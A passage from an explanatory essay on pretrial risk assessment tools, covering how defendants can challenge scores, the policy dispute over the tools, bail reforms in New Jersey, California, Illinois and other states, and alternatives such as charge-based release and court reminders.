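
Courts can make the judge's final say a stronger safeguard without new laws, for example by making it easier for defendants to challenge their scores. A defendant may have several kinds of objection, and each requires different information.

| Defendant's objection | What the defence needs |
|---|---|
| The record is wrong | The facts used for the score, with dates and case numbers |
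| The calculation is wrong | The scoring rules |
| The tool is inaccurate for people like the defendant | Local validation results for different groups |
| The tool leaves out something important | Time to collect evidence and present it to the judge |

Loomis could dispute his record and raise facts that the tool left out, but he could not check the calculation. There was also no completed validation study for Wisconsin. By contrast, a defence lawyer can check a PSA calculation if the court provides the criminal history behind it.

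Suppose the missed hearing in the 21-year-old's record belonged to another man with the same name. Removing it lowers his failure-to-appear (FTA) level from 4 to 3 and his new criminal activity (NCA) level from 5 to 4. Under the invented framework described earlier, the recommendation changes from office visits to phone calls. His lawyer could work out these changes in minutes, but might have to talk to him and call another court to find the mistake.

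The defence therefore needs the score and the record behind it before the hearing. But many lawyers do not meet their clients beforehand, and in the Utah trial no lawyers took part in the first decision. Where an earlier check is impossible, a court could schedule a second hearing within a day or two for anyone still in jail. This would take staff time, and a defendant could still spend a night in jail because of a mistake, but it would limit the harm.

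Judges who override a recommendation could make their reasons more useful by recording what kind of disagreement they had. They may think the record is wrong, know an important fact that the tool leaves out, or accept the prediction but consider the recommended action too strict or too lenient. A defendant can answer a specific reason more easily than a vague one. Judges should also explain decisions to detain someone when they follow the recommendation, because the score can be wrong in those cases too.

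The court can then check the reasons against outcomes. Suppose judges release 100 people against advice because each has a place in a treatment programme, and 20 miss court. Among 400 other released people with the same score, 128 (32%) miss court. The difference is 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 21). This would suggest that a treatment place helps to predict attendance, although the two groups might differ in other ways.

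Checking overrides that put people in jail is harder and requires methods such as comparing strict and lenient judges. Green also suggests tracking overrides to look for racial disparities.

Such audits should cover the officials who chose the tool and wrote the framework, as well as the judges. If most judges reject the same recommendation for cash bail, and the people they release usually come to court, the officials should reconsider the recommendation.

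## The policy dispute over using the tools

Before choosing a tool or writing a framework, officials have to decide whether to use risk scores at all. Support for them was once broad. In May 2017 five organisations of defence lawyers endorsed validated tools, though their updated position, *Joint Statement Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019), raised concerns about racial bias. In 2018 more than 100 civil rights and community groups objected to courts adopting the tools as a substitute for ending money bail, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted the tools for years, withdrew its support in February 2020. A few weeks earlier, Ohio's Supreme Court had dropped a proposal to give every judge in the state a risk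 tool, as The Appeal's *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support for Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* reports.

### The supporters' case

Arnold Ventures, which paid for the research behind the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), makes an argument with three main premises:

1. Money bail sorts people by wealth, so it jails poor people who pose little risk and frees richer people who pose more.
2. A score tells a judge more about risk than instinct does, or a bail schedule, which lists an amount of money for each charge.
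3. Judges who have this information will release more low-risk people and jail more of the dangerous ones.

If all this is true, a court that adopts a tool can jail fewer people without causing more crime or missed hearings.

There is good evidence that money bail keeps people in jail because they cannot pay. On one day in 2012, New Jersey's jails held more than 1,500 people, 12% of the jail population, who could not pay bail of $2,500 or less, according to the New Jersey Judiciary. But this is an argument for ending money bail, which a state can do without introducing risk scores.

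The claim about judges is the weakest. In Kentucky and Texas the early effects of scores and recommendations faded, and in Dane County the printout changed few decisions. Arnold Ventures cites Lucas County, Ohio, where pretrial crime fell and more people returned to court after the county adopted the PSA. Arnold Ventures calls these data preliminary, and they don't show what would have happened without the tool.

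Desmarais, Monahan and Austin reply that tools often fail to reduce jail populations because many judges are unwilling to release people, whatever their score. That may be true, but officials in a county with such judges then need a reason to think that a score will change the judges' minds.

### The critics' case

In 2019 a group of researchers published a statement against the tools, which 27 people had signed according to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard. Barabas, Benjamin and colleagues (2019) sent a version of it, *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, to a commission that was advising the Illinois Supreme Court on bail. Their argument has four main premises:

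1. Arrests, charges and convictions partly reflect unequal treatment of Black and Latino people, so these records distort a person's risk.
2. The tools predict outcomes that are broader than the dangers for which the law lets a judge restrict someone.
3. No tool can pick out people who are more likely than not to commit a violent crime before trial.
4. Better statistics cannot fix these problems.

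They conclude that courts should turn to other reforms.

Critics of the tools support their claim about records with research on marijuana arrests. Black Americans were 83% more likely than white Americans to be arrested for marijuana at age 22, and 235% more likely at 27, although both groups used it at similar rates. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) gives a less obvious example. In San Francisco, cases averaged 90 days for Black defendants and 77.5 days for white defendants. If people in both groups were rearrested at the same steady rate, Black defendants would be about 16% more likely to have a case still open at the next arrest. That open case adds 3 points to the PSA's score for new criminal activity (NCA).

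Desmarais, Monahan and Austin accept that the records contain racial bias, but point out that judges without a tool read the same records. Most state laws and bail schedules require judges to consider some combination of the charge, the criminal record, missed hearings and community ties. A tool at least makes the weight of each fact public, and its developers can change the weights more easily than anyone can change a judge's habits. This is a good reason to doubt that removing the tool would remove the bias, but it does not show that adding a score reduces it. The few good studies have mostly found little change in bias in either direction.

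The objection about which outcomes the tools predict is harder to answer. A judge may worry that a defendant will flee, but the tools predict any missed hearing, including one missed because of a night shift or a broken-down car. According to the Pretrial Justice Institute, only 3% of people released on felony charges never appear and are still missing after a year. The difference between fleeing and missing a hearing affects what a court should do, because a reminder can help someone who forgets hearings but will not stop someone who intends to leave the state. Colorado's tool similarly counted any new criminal filing as a danger to public safety, even one from a traffic stop.

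Barabas and colleagues cite figures on violence from the data behind the PSA. Of the people with a violence flag, 92% were not arrested for a violent crime, compared with 98% of those without one. Barabas and colleagues add that a tool designed only to maximize accuracy would predict no violence for anybody. *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, a reply to the critics in Law360, objects that the tools estimate relative risk. Both points are correct. People with a flag were four times as likely as others to be arrested for a violent crime, but most of them were not.

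Although most flagged people are harmless, jailing all of them makes sense under the formula used earlier if a violent crime is at least 11.5 times as bad as jailing someone needlessly. The PSA's own figures also show a real difference in risk between groups, which can exist even when the range of likely risk for each person is wide. This weakens the statement's other claim, that the range is so wide that nobody can tell high-risk people from low-risk people.

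The Pretrial Justice Institute had expected risk tools, combined with an end to money bail, to lower jail populations. In its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020), it said that some places released many more people but many others did not, and that racial disparities persisted in both. It concluded that success depended on a commitment to jailing fewer people and "hasn't hinged on an assessment tool." The institute now also opposes using scores to choose conditions such as curfews and drug tests, because it finds little evidence that such conditions work for people at any given score.

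Desmarais, Monahan and Austin first answered the institute in an open letter, which 19 other scholars endorsed. The two sides agree that courts should jail few people before trial, hold proper hearings before jailing anyone and help everyone else get to court. They disagree about whether risk scores help courts do this, a question that experiments could answer.

### The bail industry's case

Bail companies earn fees by guaranteeing bail for people who cannot pay the full amount, so they lose business when courts stop requiring money. Clayton (2020), in *Pretrial Risk Assessment Is Biased And Indefensible*, wrote as director of the American Bail Coalition, which represents the industry. He makes some of the same points about race as the civil rights groups, but his main argument is different:

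1. Supporters promoted the tools as scientific and objective.
2. When critics found bias, supporters replied that judges could ignore the scores.
3. A method that judges may ignore is not scientific.

Clayton concludes that risk tools can never replace money bail.

The last premise is false. A weather forecast is no less scientific because a farmer can ignore it. But Clayton has found a tension in the supporters' case, because a tool's better predictions bring no benefit in cases where judges disregard them.

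He also compares the algorithms to a map that rates everyone in a high-crime ZIP code as riskier, but the PSA, the most widely documented tool, does not use addresses. He objects to judging individuals from group data, but a bail schedule does this too, since it sets the same amount for everyone with the same charge. His demand that defendants be able to challenge a score is reasonable, and Desmarais, Monahan and Austin make it too.

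### Whether a prediction can justify jail

Even a perfectly calibrated score would not settle whether a state may jail unconvicted people for what they might do. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal law that allows judges to jail dangerous defendants before trial, but said such detention must be "the carefully limited exception". The law covered people accused of serious crimes and required prosecutors to prove the danger at a hearing by clear and convincing evidence. Defence lawyers quoted the court's phrase in the National Association for Public Defense's *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*.

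The law professor Sandra Mayson argued in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018) that the state has no better reason to jail a defendant for being dangerous than to jail anyone else who is equally dangerous. Suppose two men each have an 8% chance of committing a violent crime in the next six months, and police have just arrested one of them for shoplifting. Few people think the state may jail the other man for that risk, and by Mayson's argument the same risk doesn't justify jailing the man who was arrested.

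The 8% estimate already takes the arrest into account, so the arrest can't be counted again as evidence of danger. A better reason to treat the defendant differently from the man at home is that a court has a legitimate interest in its own case. It may need to stop a defendant from threatening a witness or leaving the country, and nobody has a comparable reason to restrict the man at home. This interest justifies restrictions that protect the case, but it gives much less support to jailing someone to prevent unrelated crimes, which is what scores for new criminal activity and violence mostly predict.

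A person can accept Mayson's argument and still want courts to use scores, because scores can also help identify people who are safe to release. Mayson herself endorsed the open letter defending the tools. The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* takes a similar position, suggesting that courts might reasonably use the tools to release more people automatically but should never use them to jail anyone without a prompt individual hearing.

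This asymmetry makes sense because the scores are better evidence for release than for detention. If a law requires clear and convincing evidence that a particular person is dangerous, a score placing them in a group in which 8% are arrested for violence is poor evidence. When the figure is only 2%, the score is fairly good evidence for release.

A tool also has less influence on detention if the law already limits who can be jailed before trial. Suppose the charges allow prosecutors to seek detention for only 200 of 1,000 defendants, and they do so for 80. A score can then affect whether the judge detains someone in at most 80 cases. It could still influence which 80 defendants the prosecutors choose and how closely the court supervises the other 920. For most defendants, a mistakenly high score would then lead to unnecessary office visits or an ankle monitor, not jail.

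### New Jersey changed the law and the tool together

New Jersey's reform began on 1 January 2017, after 62% of voters approved a constitutional amendment, according to Arnold Ventures' *The Facts on New Jersey Bail Reform*. According to MDRC, whose evaluation Arnold Ventures funded, the state made five main changes: it almost stopped using money bail, introduced the PSA with its own decision-making framework (DMF), allowed judges to detain people without bail, created a monitoring programme and set deadlines for trials.

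Both police and judges use the PSA. An officer can issue a summons, which means immediate release, or seek a warrant, which means jail until a first hearing within 48 hours. An officer considering a warrant must first obtain a PSA score.

MDRC used monthly data from January 2009 to June 2016 to predict what would have happened in 2017 without the reform. It focused on people accused of indictable offences, the state's equivalent of felonies. Under the old system, about 22% of them would have been in jail after their first hearing. Under the new one, 7% were in jail after the final release decision. The 22% includes people who would have paid bail later, so the share who stayed in jail for at least 30 days is a fairer measure. By mid-2017 that share was 8.5%, about a third lower than the predicted 13.1%.

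This is strong evidence that the reform kept people out of jail, but MDRC did not separate the tool's effect from that of the other changes. Some of its findings suggest that the tool was not the main cause:

- **Police practice.** Most of the increase in release without conditions came from police issuing more summonses. The PSA may have influenced them, but seeking a warrant had also become slower and required more paperwork. The shift began several months before the statewide launch, while officials were preparing for the reform.
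- **The threshold.** In May 2017 the state's attorney general lowered the score at which an officer may seek a warrant from 4 to 3. Warrants then rose back towards their earlier level, although the scoring formula was the same.
- **Prosecutors.** A judge cannot detain anyone unless a prosecutor asks. Outcomes at the first hearing matched the recommendation in 63% of cases, were stricter in 24% and more lenient in 13%. In more than a third of the mismatches, a prosecutor had sought detention against the advice.

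The rise in warrants may not be due to the threshold alone, because at about the same time the courts added firearm offences and other charges to the list for which the DMF recommends detention.

Later figures also reflect the whole reform package. The number of people awaiting trial in New Jersey's jails fell 44%, from 8,899 in 2015 to 4,976 in 2019, according to Evidence for Action's *Myth Busted* (2026). Arnold Ventures reports a fall of only 20% between 2015 and 2022, so part of the reduction was lost during the pandemic, when jury trials stopped and cases took longer. *Myth Busted* summarises a study that compared New Jersey with a weighted mix of places that had not reformed bail and found no evidence that the reform increased gun violence.

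Court appearance remained high without money bail. The New Jersey Judiciary reports rates of 89% to 91% from 2017 to 2019 and above 90% since. The share of released defendants charged with a new indictable offence rose from just under 14% in those years to about 20% from 2020 to 2022, then fell to 17.6% in 2023. Longer cases gave people more time to be charged again. New laws also expunged many low-level cases from the data, and the people in those cases were generally less likely to be rearrested.

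The PSA still ranks people fairly well there. Among people released in 2023, police or prosecutors charged 10.9% of those at the lowest NCA level with a new offence, compared with 66.2% at the highest. The rates of new violent charges were 20.3% for people with a violence flag and 7.7% for those without one. On these figures, jailing everyone with a flag would make sense if a violent crime were about four times as bad as jailing someone needlessly, a much lower ratio than the one for the PSA's original data. The judiciary concludes that the PSA works as intended. Its figures show that the scores predict new charges, but they cannot show whether judges would have decided differently without the scores.

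In February 2026 legislators introduced bill A4262, which would require the courts to collect more information about the reform's effects, according to LegiPlex (2026). Better records would help, but isolating the tool's effect would take a randomised trial like Dane County's.

### California rejected a tool-based system

California's legislature passed SB 10 in 2018 to replace money bail with a system built around risk scores. Generally, low-risk people would be released, medium-risk people would be released under supervision, and high-risk people would be held in jail until a hearing, where a judge would decide whether to keep them there until trial. Clayton describes the high-risk group as staying in jail until trial, which leaves out the hearing.

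The bail industry stopped SB 10 from taking effect by gathering signatures for a referendum. Some of the industry's usual opponents disliked the law too. In Upturn's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, civil rights and technology groups wrote that the proposed court rules needed substantial changes to have the best chance of being constitutional. In November 2020, about 56% of voters rejected the law. Because it never operated, nobody can evaluate its effects. The vote also does not show whether people objected to the algorithm or to ending money bail.

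Counties continued to use different tools. The Pretrial Justice Institute counted 18 using Virginia's tool, 17 using Ohio's, four using COMPAS, two using the PSA and four using tools of their own. Two people with the same record could therefore get different risk labels in neighboring counties.

Another law, SB 36, requires pretrial agencies that use a tool to validate it at least every three years and to publish information about how it works. Regular validation is useful because accuracy varies so much between places. But validation compares scores with defendants' later behaviour and doesn't examine how judges use them, so a tool could pass every time even in a county where no judge reads the scores.

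The California Supreme Court has since restricted money bail without relying on a tool. *In re Kowalczyk*, decided in April 2026, concerned Gerald Kowalczyk, a disabled and homeless man who found a credit card in January 2021 and tried to buy food with it. A judge set his bail at $75,000, and he spent six months in jail before pleading guilty. The court ruled that setting bail beyond a person's means amounts to detention, according to a Prison Policy Initiative analysis summarised by Davis Vanguard. Judges may detain people only for offences listed in the state constitution, and only after a hearing with proper safeguards. Any bail they set must be an amount the person can reasonably pay.

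This means that if the charge is not on the list, a judge can no longer respond to a high score by setting bail the defendant cannot afford. The score can still affect the conditions of release and, for listed offences, the decision to detain. According to the analysis, courts may not comply fully, as happened after *In re Humphrey*, an earlier ruling on ability to pay.

### Illinois limits the role of the score

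Illinois ended cash bail on 18 September 2023. Prosecutors can ask a judge to detain someone accused of a listed offence. They must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the person is a threat or is likely to flee, and that no conditions of release would be enough. Judges may use a risk tool, but a score cannot be the sole basis for denying release. The defence is entitled to see how the tool works and can challenge its validity.

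The law also answers one of the objections in the 2019 statement by distinguishing wilful flight from missed hearings. It does not treat an isolated missed hearing as evidence that someone will flee. A failure-to-appear (FTA) score therefore predicts something different from what an Illinois prosecutor has to prove.

The ban on relying only on a score is easy to comply with, because a judge can nearly always mention the charge as well, much as Wisconsin judges can cite other factors under *Loomis*. The list of offences and the burden of proof probably protect defendants more, because a higher court can check whether the judge applied them.

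Cash bail ended across the state on one day, so comparing jail populations before and after that date measures the effect of the whole law and cannot isolate the effect of the scores.

### Federal pressure and other state changes

On 25 August 2025 President Trump signed two executive orders against cashless bail. One directed the attorney general to list states and cities that had largely ended cash bail for crimes that threaten public safety, and directed federal agencies to identify funding that the government could withhold from those places. The other directed officials to keep more people arrested in Washington, D.C., in federal custody.

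The orders target the absence of money bail and do not forbid risk scores. A state could respond by bringing back cash bail and keeping its tool, since many counties already use both. Ending cash bail also does not require releasing everyone. In Washington, D.C., judges can detain people without setting bail. The Pretrial Justice Institute reported in 2020 that courts in the city released 88% of people before trial, and that 89% of those released were not arrested again. About 1% were arrested for a violent crime.

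Some states have made it easier to detain people charged with particular offences. In November 2025, Texas voters approved a constitutional amendment that requires judges to deny bail to people accused of certain serious felonies if prosecutors prove that bail would not secure their attendance in court or protect the public. Texas and Illinois have opposite aims, but both specify in law which charges can lead to detention.

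### Releasing people by charge

The simplest alternative to individual prediction is to release everyone accused of certain offences. New York did this on 1 January 2020, when it ended money bail and pretrial detention for nearly all misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies. Such a rule is easy to understand, treats people with the same charge alike and does not count old arrests against anyone. It also prevents a judge who fears blame from jailing a low-risk person on a minor charge.

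The weakness of a rule based on the charge is that the charge is a poor predictor of what a person will do next. Someone arrested for theft may have missed five hearings, while someone accused of a serious assault may have no record. The rule also gives more power to police and prosecutors, who choose the charge.

The Data Collaborative for Justice reported in 2023 that 44% of people released in New York City under the new rule were rearrested within two years, compared with 50% of similar people who had faced bail or detention before it. But the change seemed to increase rearrests among people with a substantial recent criminal history. The study compared people from different years and could not rule out every difference between the groups. If the pattern is real, a charge-based rule works well for most people but worst for those with such a history, whom a risk score could help identify.

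A state could respond by excluding people with several recent cases from automatic release. That rule would bring back a crude form of prediction, with a single cut-off instead of a points table. The critics' objection to using arrest records would apply to it too.

### Helping people get to court

Courts can also try to reduce missed hearings for everyone, without first ranking people by risk. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020), Fishbane, Ouss and Shah tested this in New York City with people who had received a summons for a low-level offence. A summons form redesigned to make the date and place easier to find reduced missed hearings by 13%, and text reminders reduced them by 21%.

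If 20% of defendants would otherwise miss court, a 21% reduction would prevent 42 missed hearings per 1,000 people. By the estimates described earlier, a perfect tool could have prevented about as many in Dane County by directing cash bail to the right people. The comparison is rough because people with a summons face less serious charges than people in jail, and may be more likely to miss court because they forgot. But a text message costs little and does no harm to someone who would have come anyway, so a court does not need to know who is at risk before sending it.

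Hearings by phone or video may also raise appearance rates. In New Jersey, the rate rose from about 90% to 97% in 2020, which the judiciary attributes partly to remote hearings. The pandemic changed much else about the courts that year, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Barabas and colleagues also suggest transport and flexible scheduling, which address practical reasons for missing court that a score treats as signs of risk.

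None of these measures settles what a judge should do about a man who is accused of beating his partner and has threatened to do it again. Reminders would not protect her, and a rule based on charges would only determine whether the prosecutor could ask for detention. The judge would still have to predict what the man would do, with or without a score.
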